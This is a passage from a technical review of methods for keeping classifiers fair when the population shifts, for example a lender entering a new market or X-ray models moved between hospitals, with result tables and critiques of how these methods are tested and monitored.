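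The second task was to predict repayment of mobile-phone loans as a lender expanded from one East African country to another. The data imitated a real lender's records, and the four groups were defined by sex and by being under or over 35. The table shows results on the target data, including the largest difference in average score between any two groups, in percentage points.

| Method | Health costs, AUC | Health costs, gap | Loans, AUC | Loans, gap |
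|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labelled target data | 0.800 | 19.4 | 0.658 | 4.9 |
| Trained on source, no adaptation | 0.799 | 18.9 | 0.642 | 2.5 |
| Covariate-shift weights only | 0.786 | 12.3 | 0.639 | 2.7 |
| Fairness weights only | 0.799 | 11.5 | 0.640 | 2.5 |
| PCCS (δ = 0.05) | 0.788 | 9.7 | 0.630 | 1.5 |
| TFCS (λ = 100 for health, 0.01 for loans) | 0.708 | 1.4 | 0.639 | 1.8 |

An older method achieved much of PCCS's improvement on health costs without combining the two corrections. It reweights the source data for fairness and ignores the shift. It cut the gap from 18.9 to 11.5 points, while PCCS cut it to 9.7.

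TFCS almost removed the gap but lowered AUC considerably. Coston and colleagues chose a very large λ to show how much parity was achievable. In the target data, the share of people with high costs was 35 percentage points higher among white women than among Black men. Equal average scores must therefore be wrong by at least about 18 points for one or both of these groups.

On the loan data, covariate-shift weights alone slightly widened the gap in average scores. Small gaps in scores came with larger gaps in approval rates, because the lender approved only applicants whose predicted chance of repayment was above 75%. The largest difference in approval rates was 8.1 points without adaptation, 3.3 with PCCS and 4.4 with TFCS. Raising λ further did not help TFCS.

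These figures have no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also measure only parity in scores and approvals, not equal opportunity or equalised odds.

Neither method works for a lender that has no group records for either population. PCCS needs group records from the source population to impose its constraint, and TFCS needs them from the target population to calculate its fairness loss.

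### Borrowing groups from another dataset

If the lender's own data contain no groups, an unrelated dataset might. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, train a proxy on a side dataset that records groups but not the outcome of interest. They then train the main classifier so that its internal representations are as independent as possible of the proxy's. For two groups, they prove that

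dependence on the true group ≤ dependence on the predicted group + constant × (proxy's error on the side dataset + half the distance between the datasets + λ)

Here λ is the best available single proxy's combined error on the two datasets. The theorem assumes that P(A | X) is the same in both datasets, which was not true for applicants with features x.

The experiments used short biographies to predict which of 28 occupations a person had. The gap is the root mean square difference between women's and men's true positive rates across occupations. The side dataset in the last two rows consists of generated descriptions of people, with common gendered words removed to make it less like the biographies.

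| Training data for the proxy | Proxy's accuracy on biographies | Gap, in points | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proxy or fairness penalty | – | 14.9 | 82.3% |
| 1% of the biographies | 99.0% | 11.0 | 82.4% |
| 8,640 synthetic sentences | 98.1% | 11.1 | 82.2% |
| Altered descriptions, no adaptation | 75.3% | 13.2 | 82.5% |
| Altered descriptions, with adaptation | 98.0% | 11.3 | 82.4% |

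The adaptation in the last row penalises the Wasserstein distance between the proxy's representations of the two datasets. It restored most of the benefit, but even the best proxy left a gap of 11 points.

Biographies are a favourable case. A proxy can be 99% accurate only if the text nearly always reveals the person's gender, in which case P(A | X) can change little between datasets. Income and address reveal race much less clearly. Leteno and colleagues also report the adapted proxy's best accuracy on the biographies, but a developer without recorded gender could not tell when training had reached it.

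*Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation* (Liang and colleagues, 2022) likewise transfers information about gender from a related domain to customers whose gender is unknown, for example in credit card approval. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) measures gaps between groups instead of reducing them. It combines separate datasets and finds every joint distribution consistent with them, and it can still give useful estimates when the datasets disagree about the variables they share.

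### No groups in either population

In 2021, Manan Singh found no earlier method for a covariate shift with groups missing from both populations. Manan Singh (2021), in *Fair Classification under Covariate Shift and Missing Protected Attribute*, combined two existing ideas. Importance weights correct the source loss for the shift. In place of the sensitive attribute, experts choose related features that they expect to correlate with it, and a penalty discourages predictions that correlate with those features in the target:

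source loss weighted by w_CS + η × (sum over related features of |covariance with the predictions|)

Sex was the missing attribute. The related features in Adult were marital status, family relationship and weekly working hours, and those in MEPS included pregnancy and income. The source data covered people below the median age in Adult and below the median income in MEPS, and the target data covered people above those medians. The table shows results on the target averaged over five runs, including the demographic parity gap between women and men.

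| Method | Adult, AUC | Adult, gap | MEPS, AUC | MEPS, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.857 | 0.298 | 0.812 | 0.128 |
| Importance weights only | 0.867 | 0.248 | 0.774 | 0.050 |
| Related features removed | 0.783 | 0.100 | 0.803 | 0.060 |
| Combined method, η = 0.00001 | 0.867 | 0.243 | 0.784 | 0.065 |
| Combined method, η = 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.040 | 0.788 | 0.210 |

The combined method was not clearly better than removing the related features. On MEPS, a stronger penalty mostly widened the gap, and a lender without group records would not have noticed.

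The covariance that the penalty measures has two parts, which may explain the result. If a group makes up a share p of the population,

covariance of feature and prediction = average covariance within the groups + p(1 − p) × (difference in the feature between groups) × (gap in predictions)

Suppose the groups are equal in size, the related feature differs between them by 0.4 and the gap in predictions is 0.2. The second part is then 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the covariance within the groups is −0.02, the total and the penalty are both zero, although the gap is still 0.2. Training can therefore lower the penalty by changing the covariance within groups, which can widen the gap.

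The experiment was also a poor test of importance weighting. It split Adult by age, so no one in the target was the same age as anyone in the source, and the weights could not make the source resemble the target. The split of MEPS by income has the same flaw. Finally, the training runs used target data to decide when to stop, and calculating the full validation loss would require outcomes that a lender in a new market does not have.

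### Related problems that have solutions

Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses parts of this problem but appears to leave the whole unsolved. Robust methods such as distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) need no group labels, but they limit the worst-case loss rather than the gaps between groups. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) makes such methods less pessimistic by using unlabelled target inputs to rule out worst cases that don't fit the target, but it does not address fairness.

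*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* considers source data that lack one combination of label and group, such as a lender's records with no defaulters from group B. The paper shows that a developer can still recover the correct predictions for the target, but the method is again designed for accuracy rather than fairness.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also extend their correction to unrecorded subgroups, provided that the source data include two more variables. One is a noisy indicator of the subgroup, such as the region where a patient lives. The other is a summary, such as a doctor's notes, that fully accounts for the relationship between the features and the label within each subgroup. The correction distinguishes the subgroups without naming them, so a developer would not know whether any of them matched a legally protected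 group.

### How much would a small target sample help?

Since no method reliably replaces missing records, a lender could ask a small number of people in the new market for their group and wait for their outcomes. Schumann, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains*, study how to combine such a sample with plentiful source data. Their version of equal opportunity compares false positive rates, so it concerns people with a negative label, such as defaulters. They prove that, with high probability,

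target gap ≤ source gap + ½ d₀ + ½ d₁ + sampling error + λ

where d₀ and d₁ measure how far the source and target differ among negatively labelled people in groups 0 and 1. Half of each distance is the largest difference, between source and target, in the share of these people on whom two of the available models disagree. The last term is small if one model can do well on these people in both populations. For false positive rates it can be zero, because a model that rejects everyone makes no errors on people with negative labels.

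In the two-band example, 25% of group B's defaulters are in the high band in the source and 7.7% in the target. Half the distance is therefore 0.173 for group B and zero for group A. The source gap is zero, so the bound is 0.173 apart from sampling error. The actual gap in the target is also 0.173.

The bound weights each group equally. Ordinary domain adaptation, which makes the source and target look alike overall, can neglect a small group. If a group makes up 5% of both populations, a complete change in its features moves the overall share of people in any category by at most five percentage points. A bound for equalised odds needs four distances, one for each combination of group and label. Estimating any of these distances requires target data with both groups and outcomes, so a lender without such data cannot use the theorem to certify fairness.

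The training method adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. A fairness penalty reduces the difference between groups' predictions for people with negative labels. A transfer penalty reduces the difference between source and target predictions, also for people with negative labels, using data in which each group has equal weight.

The experiments in *Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* transferred fairness from one sensitive attribute to another within one dataset. The source had about 1,000 people from each group of the first attribute, and the target in the table had 50 from each group of the second. The figures are gaps in false positive rates, averaged over 30 runs.

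| Dataset and transfer | Fairness penalty on source | Fairness penalty on target | Fairness penalty on both | Both, plus transfer penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex to race | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| Adult, race to sex | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| COMPAS, sex to race | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS, race to sex | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

The transfer penalty gave the smallest gap in every row, though on Adult the advantage was within the variation between runs. With 1,000 people from each target group, it still gave the smallest gaps on COMPAS but not on Adult. Each reported gap is the smallest reached at any penalty strength, so a developer who has to set the strengths in advance should expect larger gaps.

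A sample of 50 defaulters from each group would also be too small to confirm the result, because with false positive rates near 10%, the measured gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.06 from sampling error alone.

Transfer between attributes also matters when a model is used abroad, where the law may protect different groups. Palakkadavath, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fair Domain Generalization with Heterogeneous Sensitive Attributes Across Domains* that earlier studies of fairness in unseen populations assumed a single sensitive attribute that was the same everywhere.

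### Which records does each method need?

The table compares these methods with earlier ones. All of them need outcomes in the source data. Some methods, including those of Rezaei and colleagues and of Asiaee and Aryan, also use a person's group when making each decision. PCCS and TFCS do not, and neither did STABLE in the experiments of Taturyan and colleagues.

| Method | Groups in source | Groups in target | Other information about the target | Aim |
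|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schumann and colleagues | Yes | Yes, small sample | Inputs and outcomes | Equal false positive rates |
| Importance-weighted constraints | Yes | Yes | Inputs | Any of the three criteria |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Inputs | Equal opportunity |
| Asiaee and Aryan | Yes | Yes | Inputs | Demographic parity |
| TFCS (Coston and colleagues) | No | Yes | Inputs | Equal average scores |
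| PCCS (Coston and colleagues) | Yes | No | Inputs | Equal average scores, indirectly |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, recorded subgroups | Yes | No | Inputs | Accuracy |
| Shifty | Yes | No | Shares of the shifting attribute, or their range | A gap within a chosen limit |
| STABLE (Taturyan and colleagues) | Yes | No | Range of group shares | Small gap and stable approval rate |
| Leaving out unstable features | Yes | No | Causal diagram of what can change | Same gap as in the source |
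| Leteno and colleagues | No, but in a side dataset | No | None | Predictions independent of group |
| Manan Singh | No, related features instead | No | Inputs | Demographic parity, with no clear gain |
| DRO and ARL | No | No | None | Better results for the worst-served people |

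## How should fairness on a new population be tested?

Once a lender has groups and outcomes for some applicants in the new market, it can measure the fairness gap there directly. How much the measurement means depends mainly on the size of the smallest group. If two groups have true positive rates near 0.7 and the sample contains n repayers from each, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the measured gap by

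1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

If the lender wants to show that the true gap is at most 5 percentage points, a cautious rule is to pass the model only if the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero.

| Repayers per group | Margin of error, in points | Chance of passing if the true gap is 0 | Chance of passing if the true gap is 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±12.7 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | ±4.0 | 37% | 14% |
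| 2,500 | ±2.5 | 94% | 34% |
| 10,000 | ±1.3 | Over 99% | 87% |

With 100 repayers per group, no result can pass, because even a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of 12 points. A finding of "no significant difference" is equally weak evidence of fairness, because at this sample size even a measured gap of 10 points is not significant.

If a group makes up 5% of applicants and 60% of its members repay, the lender needs about 83,000 applicants to get 2,500 repayers from that group. More data on the larger group hardly helps, because with 100 repayers from the small group, the margin of error is still 9 points even with an unlimited number from the larger one. A lender that can choose whom to follow up should therefore sample the small group more heavily.

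The formula is unreliable when a group is very small or a rate is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the lender approves 70 of 100 repayers from group A and all 20 from group B. The formula treats group B's rate of 100% as exact, and puts the gap between 21 and 39 points. A Newcombe interval combines separate intervals for the two groups' rates, and here it runs from 12 to 40 points. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) uses Newcombe intervals for gaps in demographic parity.

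Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that when several groups are compared, the measured difference between the best-served and worst-served is above zero even if the model serves them all equally well. With 100 repayers in each of four groups and equal true rates of 0.7, the largest measured difference averages about 9 points. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore compare each observed difference with the differences that arise by chance in 1,000 resamples. They resample patients, not images, because one hospital's test set contains 44,636 chest X-rays from only 11,179 patients. If all of a patient's images gave the same result, resampling images would make the margin of error look half as wide as it is.

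### The worst gap within a stated distance

A test sample describes one market in one period. To cover more, an auditor can repeat the test in several real populations, or calculate the worst gap over a set of hypothetical ones. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, take the second approach. A model passes their audit with tolerance ε if

the largest |fairness gap under Q|, over all Q with W(Q, sample) ≤ δ, is at most ε

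W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far people's features would have to move to turn the sample into Q. The Wasserstein ball includes distributions with applicants unlike anyone in the sample, whereas the chi-square ball used in distributionally robust optimisation only includes reweightings of the people already in it.

For equal opportunity, the calculation works as follows:

1. For each repayer, find the distance from their features to the nearest point where the model's decision would change.
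2. List the people whose reversal would widen the gap. These are the rejected repayers in one group and the approved repayers in the other.
3. Reverse these people's decisions, starting with those who widen the gap most for the distance they use. Stop when the total distance allowed by δ runs out.
4. Add the result to the measured gap. Repeat with the groups swapped, and keep the larger figure.

Step 3 gives the exact optimum if the auditor may count a fraction of the last person, and it takes little more time than sorting a list. Finding the distances is harder. The algorithm, DRUNE, finds them with Newton's method, so it needs a model with a smooth score. The theory also assumes that the model does not take the sensitive attribute as an input.

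Small groups are harder to certify, even without sampling error. Suppose the sample has 10,000 people and the auditor limits the average squared distance to δ², with δ = 0.01. The squared distances can then add up to at most 1. Reversing a decision at a distance of 0.1 uses 0.01 of that total, so the auditor can reverse 100 such decisions. If all 100 are about repayers in a group with 3,000 repayers, the group's true positive rate changes by 3.3 percentage points. If the group has only 300 repayers, the rate changes by 33 points.

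The finite-sample theorem covers the population the sample came from. If the sample is large enough and the radius δ exceeds α/√N, where N is the sample size, then with a chosen probability the worst gap calculated from the sample is at least as large as the true gap. This holds for every model in the family at once, so the auditor can use the training data. To also cover a target at distance δ from that population, the auditor has to enlarge the radius to δ + α/√N. The constant α depends on the confidence level and on the number and range of the model's parameters, so a large network may need a very large sample.

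To measure how unstable ordinary audits are, Ehyaei and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from each of eight datasets. The measured gaps varied widely, especially on HELOC, a dataset of home equity credit applications. They then trained 10,000 models on different HELOC samples of 1,000. With δ = 0.01, the worst-case gap was usually larger than the true gap, as the theory predicts. However, they used the gap on the full dataset as the true gap, so this experiment tested protection against sampling error, not against a new population.

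The audit also assigns an infinite distance to any change in a person's group or label, so the share of each combination of group and label stays fixed. This matters little for equalised odds, because those shares do not affect the error rates, but it matters a lot for demographic parity. In the two-band example, group B's repayment rate falls from 60% to 48%, so the target population lies outside the ball however large δ is.

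The theory sets a minimum for δ, but the auditor has to judge how large a shift to prepare for. An auditor could measure the distance between past years or between existing branches, separately for the repayers and defaulters in each group, and use the largest distance as δ. Unlabelled applications from the new market give only a lower bound, because repayers and defaulters may have moved in opposite directions and left the overall distribution almost unchanged. The auditor could also report the smallest δ at which the gap exceeds the limit, and let readers compare it with past changes. All these figures depend on how the auditor scales the features, for example whether a year of age counts as much as $1,000 of income.

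### Shifts made by resampling

Worst-case calculations do not show which shifts happen in practice, so researchers also need test data. Researchers who resample Adult or COMPAS know exactly what changed and can vary the strength of the shift, but they also choose what kind of shift the method is tested on.

A test of TabPFN, the model pretrained on synthetic tables, shows how much this decision matters. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) altered the training data by removing 70% of a chosen subgroup, such as women with long working hours in Adult or minority students with high admission test scores in a dataset on law students. They then compared training on 500 of the remaining people with training on 500 drawn at random. The table shows gaps averaged over two sensitive attributes per dataset, with logistic regression for comparison.

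| Dataset and model | Demographic parity gap, random data | Demographic parity gap, biased data | Equalised-odds gap, random data | Equalised-odds gap, biased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Adult, TabPFN | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Bank, logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Bank, TabPFN | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Law, logistic regression | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
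| Law, TabPFN | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.33 |

For both models, biased data widened the fairness gaps on Adult and narrowed them on the other two datasets. A tester who constructs the shift can therefore find either a wider or a narrower gap. Pretraining did not consistently improve fairness, although TabPFN was more accurate on the bank data. The selection also depended partly on the outcome, so this was not a pure covariate shift.

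Results on Adult also depend on its income threshold of $50,000, as Ding and colleagues found by reconstructing the dataset from census records. That threshold lay at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, so predicting "below $50,000" is right for nearly nine in ten people in those groups. Logistic regression was 85% accurate overall but over 91% accurate for Black people and for women, although models are usually less accurate for disadvantaged groups. With a threshold near $25,000, achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy considerably more than it did at $50,000. The ranking of fairness methods on Adult may therefore not hold for other tasks.

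### Census data by state and year

Ding and colleagues created ACS Income and four other prediction tasks from the American Community Survey. Each task covers the 50 states and Puerto Rico for every year from 2014 to 2018, which gives 255 datasets per task. The income task has about 1.66 million records for 2018.

In one experiment, boosted decision trees were trained on data from a single state, and their thresholds were adjusted so that racial groups there received positive predictions at equal rates (demographic parity). When the model was applied to other states, parity often did not carry over, and the gap between groups varied substantially from state to state. Without the adjustment, moving to another state could make the gap larger or smaller. The adjustment lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly 5 points in others.

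Over time, by contrast, a model trained on national data from 2014 lost a little accuracy by 2018, while its demographic parity gap stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness method. The gap may be less stable in smaller areas, because Chen and colleagues found that it could grow over the same four years in models for individual states. Changes in different states could also cancel out in the national figures.

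A national lender has to decide whether to adjust one model for the whole country or a separate model for each state. Ding and colleagues compared the two approaches by measuring the nationwide gap in positive predictions between white and Black people.

| Model | Accuracy | National gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no adjustment | 81.7% | 17.7 |
| One model, adjusted nationally | 79.2% | 0.3 |
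| A model per state, no adjustment | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| A model per state, adjusted in each | 80.2% | −0.6 |

Separate models were more accurate and had about the same national gap. But the national gap does not measure whether the single adjusted model treats the groups equally in any given state.

A later experiment gives less reason to expect ordinary fairness methods to help across states. In *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026), researchers trained models on Californians to predict who has public health insurance, then tested them on 5,000 people from each of eight states, including California. When the groups were men and women, three established fairness methods gave almost the same results as an unconstrained model in every state. The paper's own method had the most equal opportunity ratio between racial groups in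 all eight states. For men and women, though, its predictions were worse than the competitors' in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where the share of people with coverage was very different.

### Faces in photographs, paintings and sketches

Images allow much larger shifts than census records do. In *Face4FairShifts*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 100,000 images of faces in four visual styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The task is to decide whether a face is elderly. They tested fairness methods on a random fifth of the pooled images and, separately, on a style left out of training. The table gives the range across methods.

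| Groups compared | Demographic parity gap, pooled test | Demographic parity gap, unseen style | Accuracy, pooled test | Accuracy, unseen style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.07–0.09 | 0.13–0.15 | 75–79% | 75–82% |
| Black and non-Black people | 0.14–0.16 | 0.16–0.18 | 74–76% | 69–75% |

The gap between men and women was clearly larger on unseen styles, although accuracy was no lower, so stable accuracy is not evidence of stable fairness. But the pooled test used five methods and the test on unseen styles used six different ones, so some of the difference may come from the methods rather than the shift. The labels are annotators' judgements of appearance, including the age and race of cartoon characters. A move from photographs to sketches shows how a model performs under an extreme change in inputs, but a lender could learn little from it about a new region.

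### Hospitals

Medical imaging involves real shifts and decisions that matter to patients. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on a merged set of five datasets from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They compared how often the models missed disease in each group. The frequency of disease, the images and how both related to the groups all changed between sites, so this is another case of a mixed shift.

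In the Boston data, an unconstrained model for detecting an enlarged heart had false negative rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those under 40. Established methods such as GroupDRO could close this gap with little loss in ranking quality. To test whether models with smaller gaps in Boston also had smaller gaps elsewhere, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two for each of 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic attribute.

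The correlation between models' fairness in Boston and their fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, with groups defined by age. For collapsed lungs, with groups defined by sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative and three were weakly positive, but overall ranking quality carried over well in every case.

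A gap in error rates can open when a shift harms one group more than another. One model, trained in California to recognise X-rays without disease, wrongly cleared sick men and women there at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 higher for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points between them.

Results from Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that some gaps of this kind come from the decision threshold. They tested 117 chest X-ray models built on nine public image encoders. Within each of two hospitals, no model differed significantly between racial groups in how well it ranked sick patients above healthy ones. But when all groups shared one threshold, false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays. A test that reports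 only ranking quality would miss these differences, and a hospital may be able to reduce them by changing thresholds instead of retraining. Similarly, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that models moved to another dataset typically kept finding disease but produced more false alarms, though it did not compare groups.

Lotfinia and colleagues also warn against merging hospitals in a test set. All of their 552 Hispanic test patients with chest X-rays came from one hospital, so a difference between ethnic groups in the merged data could be a difference between hospitals. The same concern applies to the merged test set of Yang and colleagues.

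Larger pretrained models have not removed the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* used five chest X-ray datasets from several countries to test a model trained on images and text. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and these differences between groups were larger than those of board-certified radiologists.

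Few medical studies run such tests. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of fetal ultrasound and found that 35% tested a model at a hospital that had not supplied training data and 14% compared groups of patients. Of the 11 studies that compared groups, five found significant accuracy gaps of more than 5 points. None of the 78 had set a limit on the gap in advance.

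### Choosing settings without target labels

Every method has settings, such as the weight of a fairness penalty or when to stop training. A developer without target labels has to choose them on source data, where a model can also satisfy a fairness constraint by fitting chance patterns. The hospital results show that choosing settings this way can mislead the developer even when source data are plentiful.

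Yang and colleagues compared eight selection rules that use only source data. They first kept the models whose overall ranking quality was close to the best, then applied each rule and measured the selected model's gap at the external sites. Their benchmark was an "oracle" that picks the model with the smallest gap on the target data. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, diagnosis and attribute, choosing the model whose internal features contained the least information about a patient's group led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest source gap. The most successful training method also removed group information from those features.

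This advice may not suit other fields. If group membership affects the outcome directly, as sex does for breast cancer, removing information about it can harm patients. In the comparison, each dataset also had its own decision threshold, chosen to balance missed cases and false alarms. A new hospital would need labelled local data to choose its threshold this way.

Published comparisons often differ in what data the developer can see. Rezaei and colleagues tuned as if source and target were the same, Manan Singh used target data to decide when to stop, and Schumann and colleagues reported the smallest gap at any penalty strength. Taturyan and colleagues chose STABLE's settings using data from three states that were in neither the training nor the test data. This approach is realistic for a lender that already has outcomes from several markets, but it prepares the model only for differences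 like those between those markets.

Choosing settings on the test data can make a poor method look good. Suppose 12 settings all give a true gap of 5 points, and the test has 100 repayers per group. If the sampling errors are independent, the smallest of the 12 measured gaps will average less than one point. Errors on the same test sample are usually correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. A developer with some labelled target data can avoid this by choosing settings on one part and reporting the gap on another. A fair comparison between methods must also give each the same tuning data and a similar number of attempts.

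### Monitoring after deployment

A model that passes its test can become unfair later, so Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DriftFair*, propose a system that checks new data and retrains only when a shift does harm:

1. Measure the model's accuracy and fairness on held-out source data.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the model's errors, and use its branches to find regions of low accuracy. Mark those that involve a sensitive attribute as prone to unfairness.
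3. In the new data, measure the share of people in the marked regions and the model's fairness score. If the share has risen or the score has fallen by more than a set amount, treat the shift as harmful.
4. Create synthetic training examples that extend from fairly treated cases towards the marked regions. Retrain the model and check it again.

Social scientists help choose the sensitive attributes, the fairness measure and the thresholds for harm. They also interpret the regions, which the tree describes with rules. One rule in the tests covered African-American families who lived in a mobile home, made more than $1,000 a year from agricultural sales and received above-average public assistance.

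The lender can monitor the share of people in marked regions before any outcomes arrive, but this check can miss a serious shift. In the two-band example, the model treats both groups alike within each band, and group membership does not help predict its errors. The system would therefore mark no region, even though the gap in true positive rates grows from zero to 0.333. The lender would see the change at once by monitoring approval rates by group, but could calculate the equal-opportunity score only after learning the outcomes of both approved and rejected applicants.

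Hulcelle and colleagues used US census records from 2021 to test the system on predicting whether a family owns its home. They trained on California and used every other state as new data, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They also divided 1,881 COMPAS records into source and target sets with different racial compositions. In the results below, a fairness score of 1 means that men and women have equal rates.

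| Data | Score | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | Equal opportunity | 0.989 | 0.990 |
| COMPAS, trained for equal opportunity | Equal opportunity | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| COMPAS, trained for both criteria | Equal opportunity | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| COMPAS, trained for both criteria | Demographic parity | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Retraining changed almost nothing. The home-ownership model already treated men and women nearly equally, so there was little unfairness to correct, and on COMPAS the changes were far smaller than the variation between runs. In Florida, one region that the system marked as harmful contained three people. These tests do not show that retraining can restore fairness after a shift has reduced it, although Hulcelle and colleagues conclude that the system maintains fairness under shift.

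Repeated checks are also subject to sampling error. A lender that tests for a gap every month at the 95% level has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in two years, even if the true gap is always zero. If 100 loans per group are repaid each month, a single month's margin of error is about 13 points. Reaching a margin of 2.5 points would take 25 months of data, and the applicants may have changed again by then.
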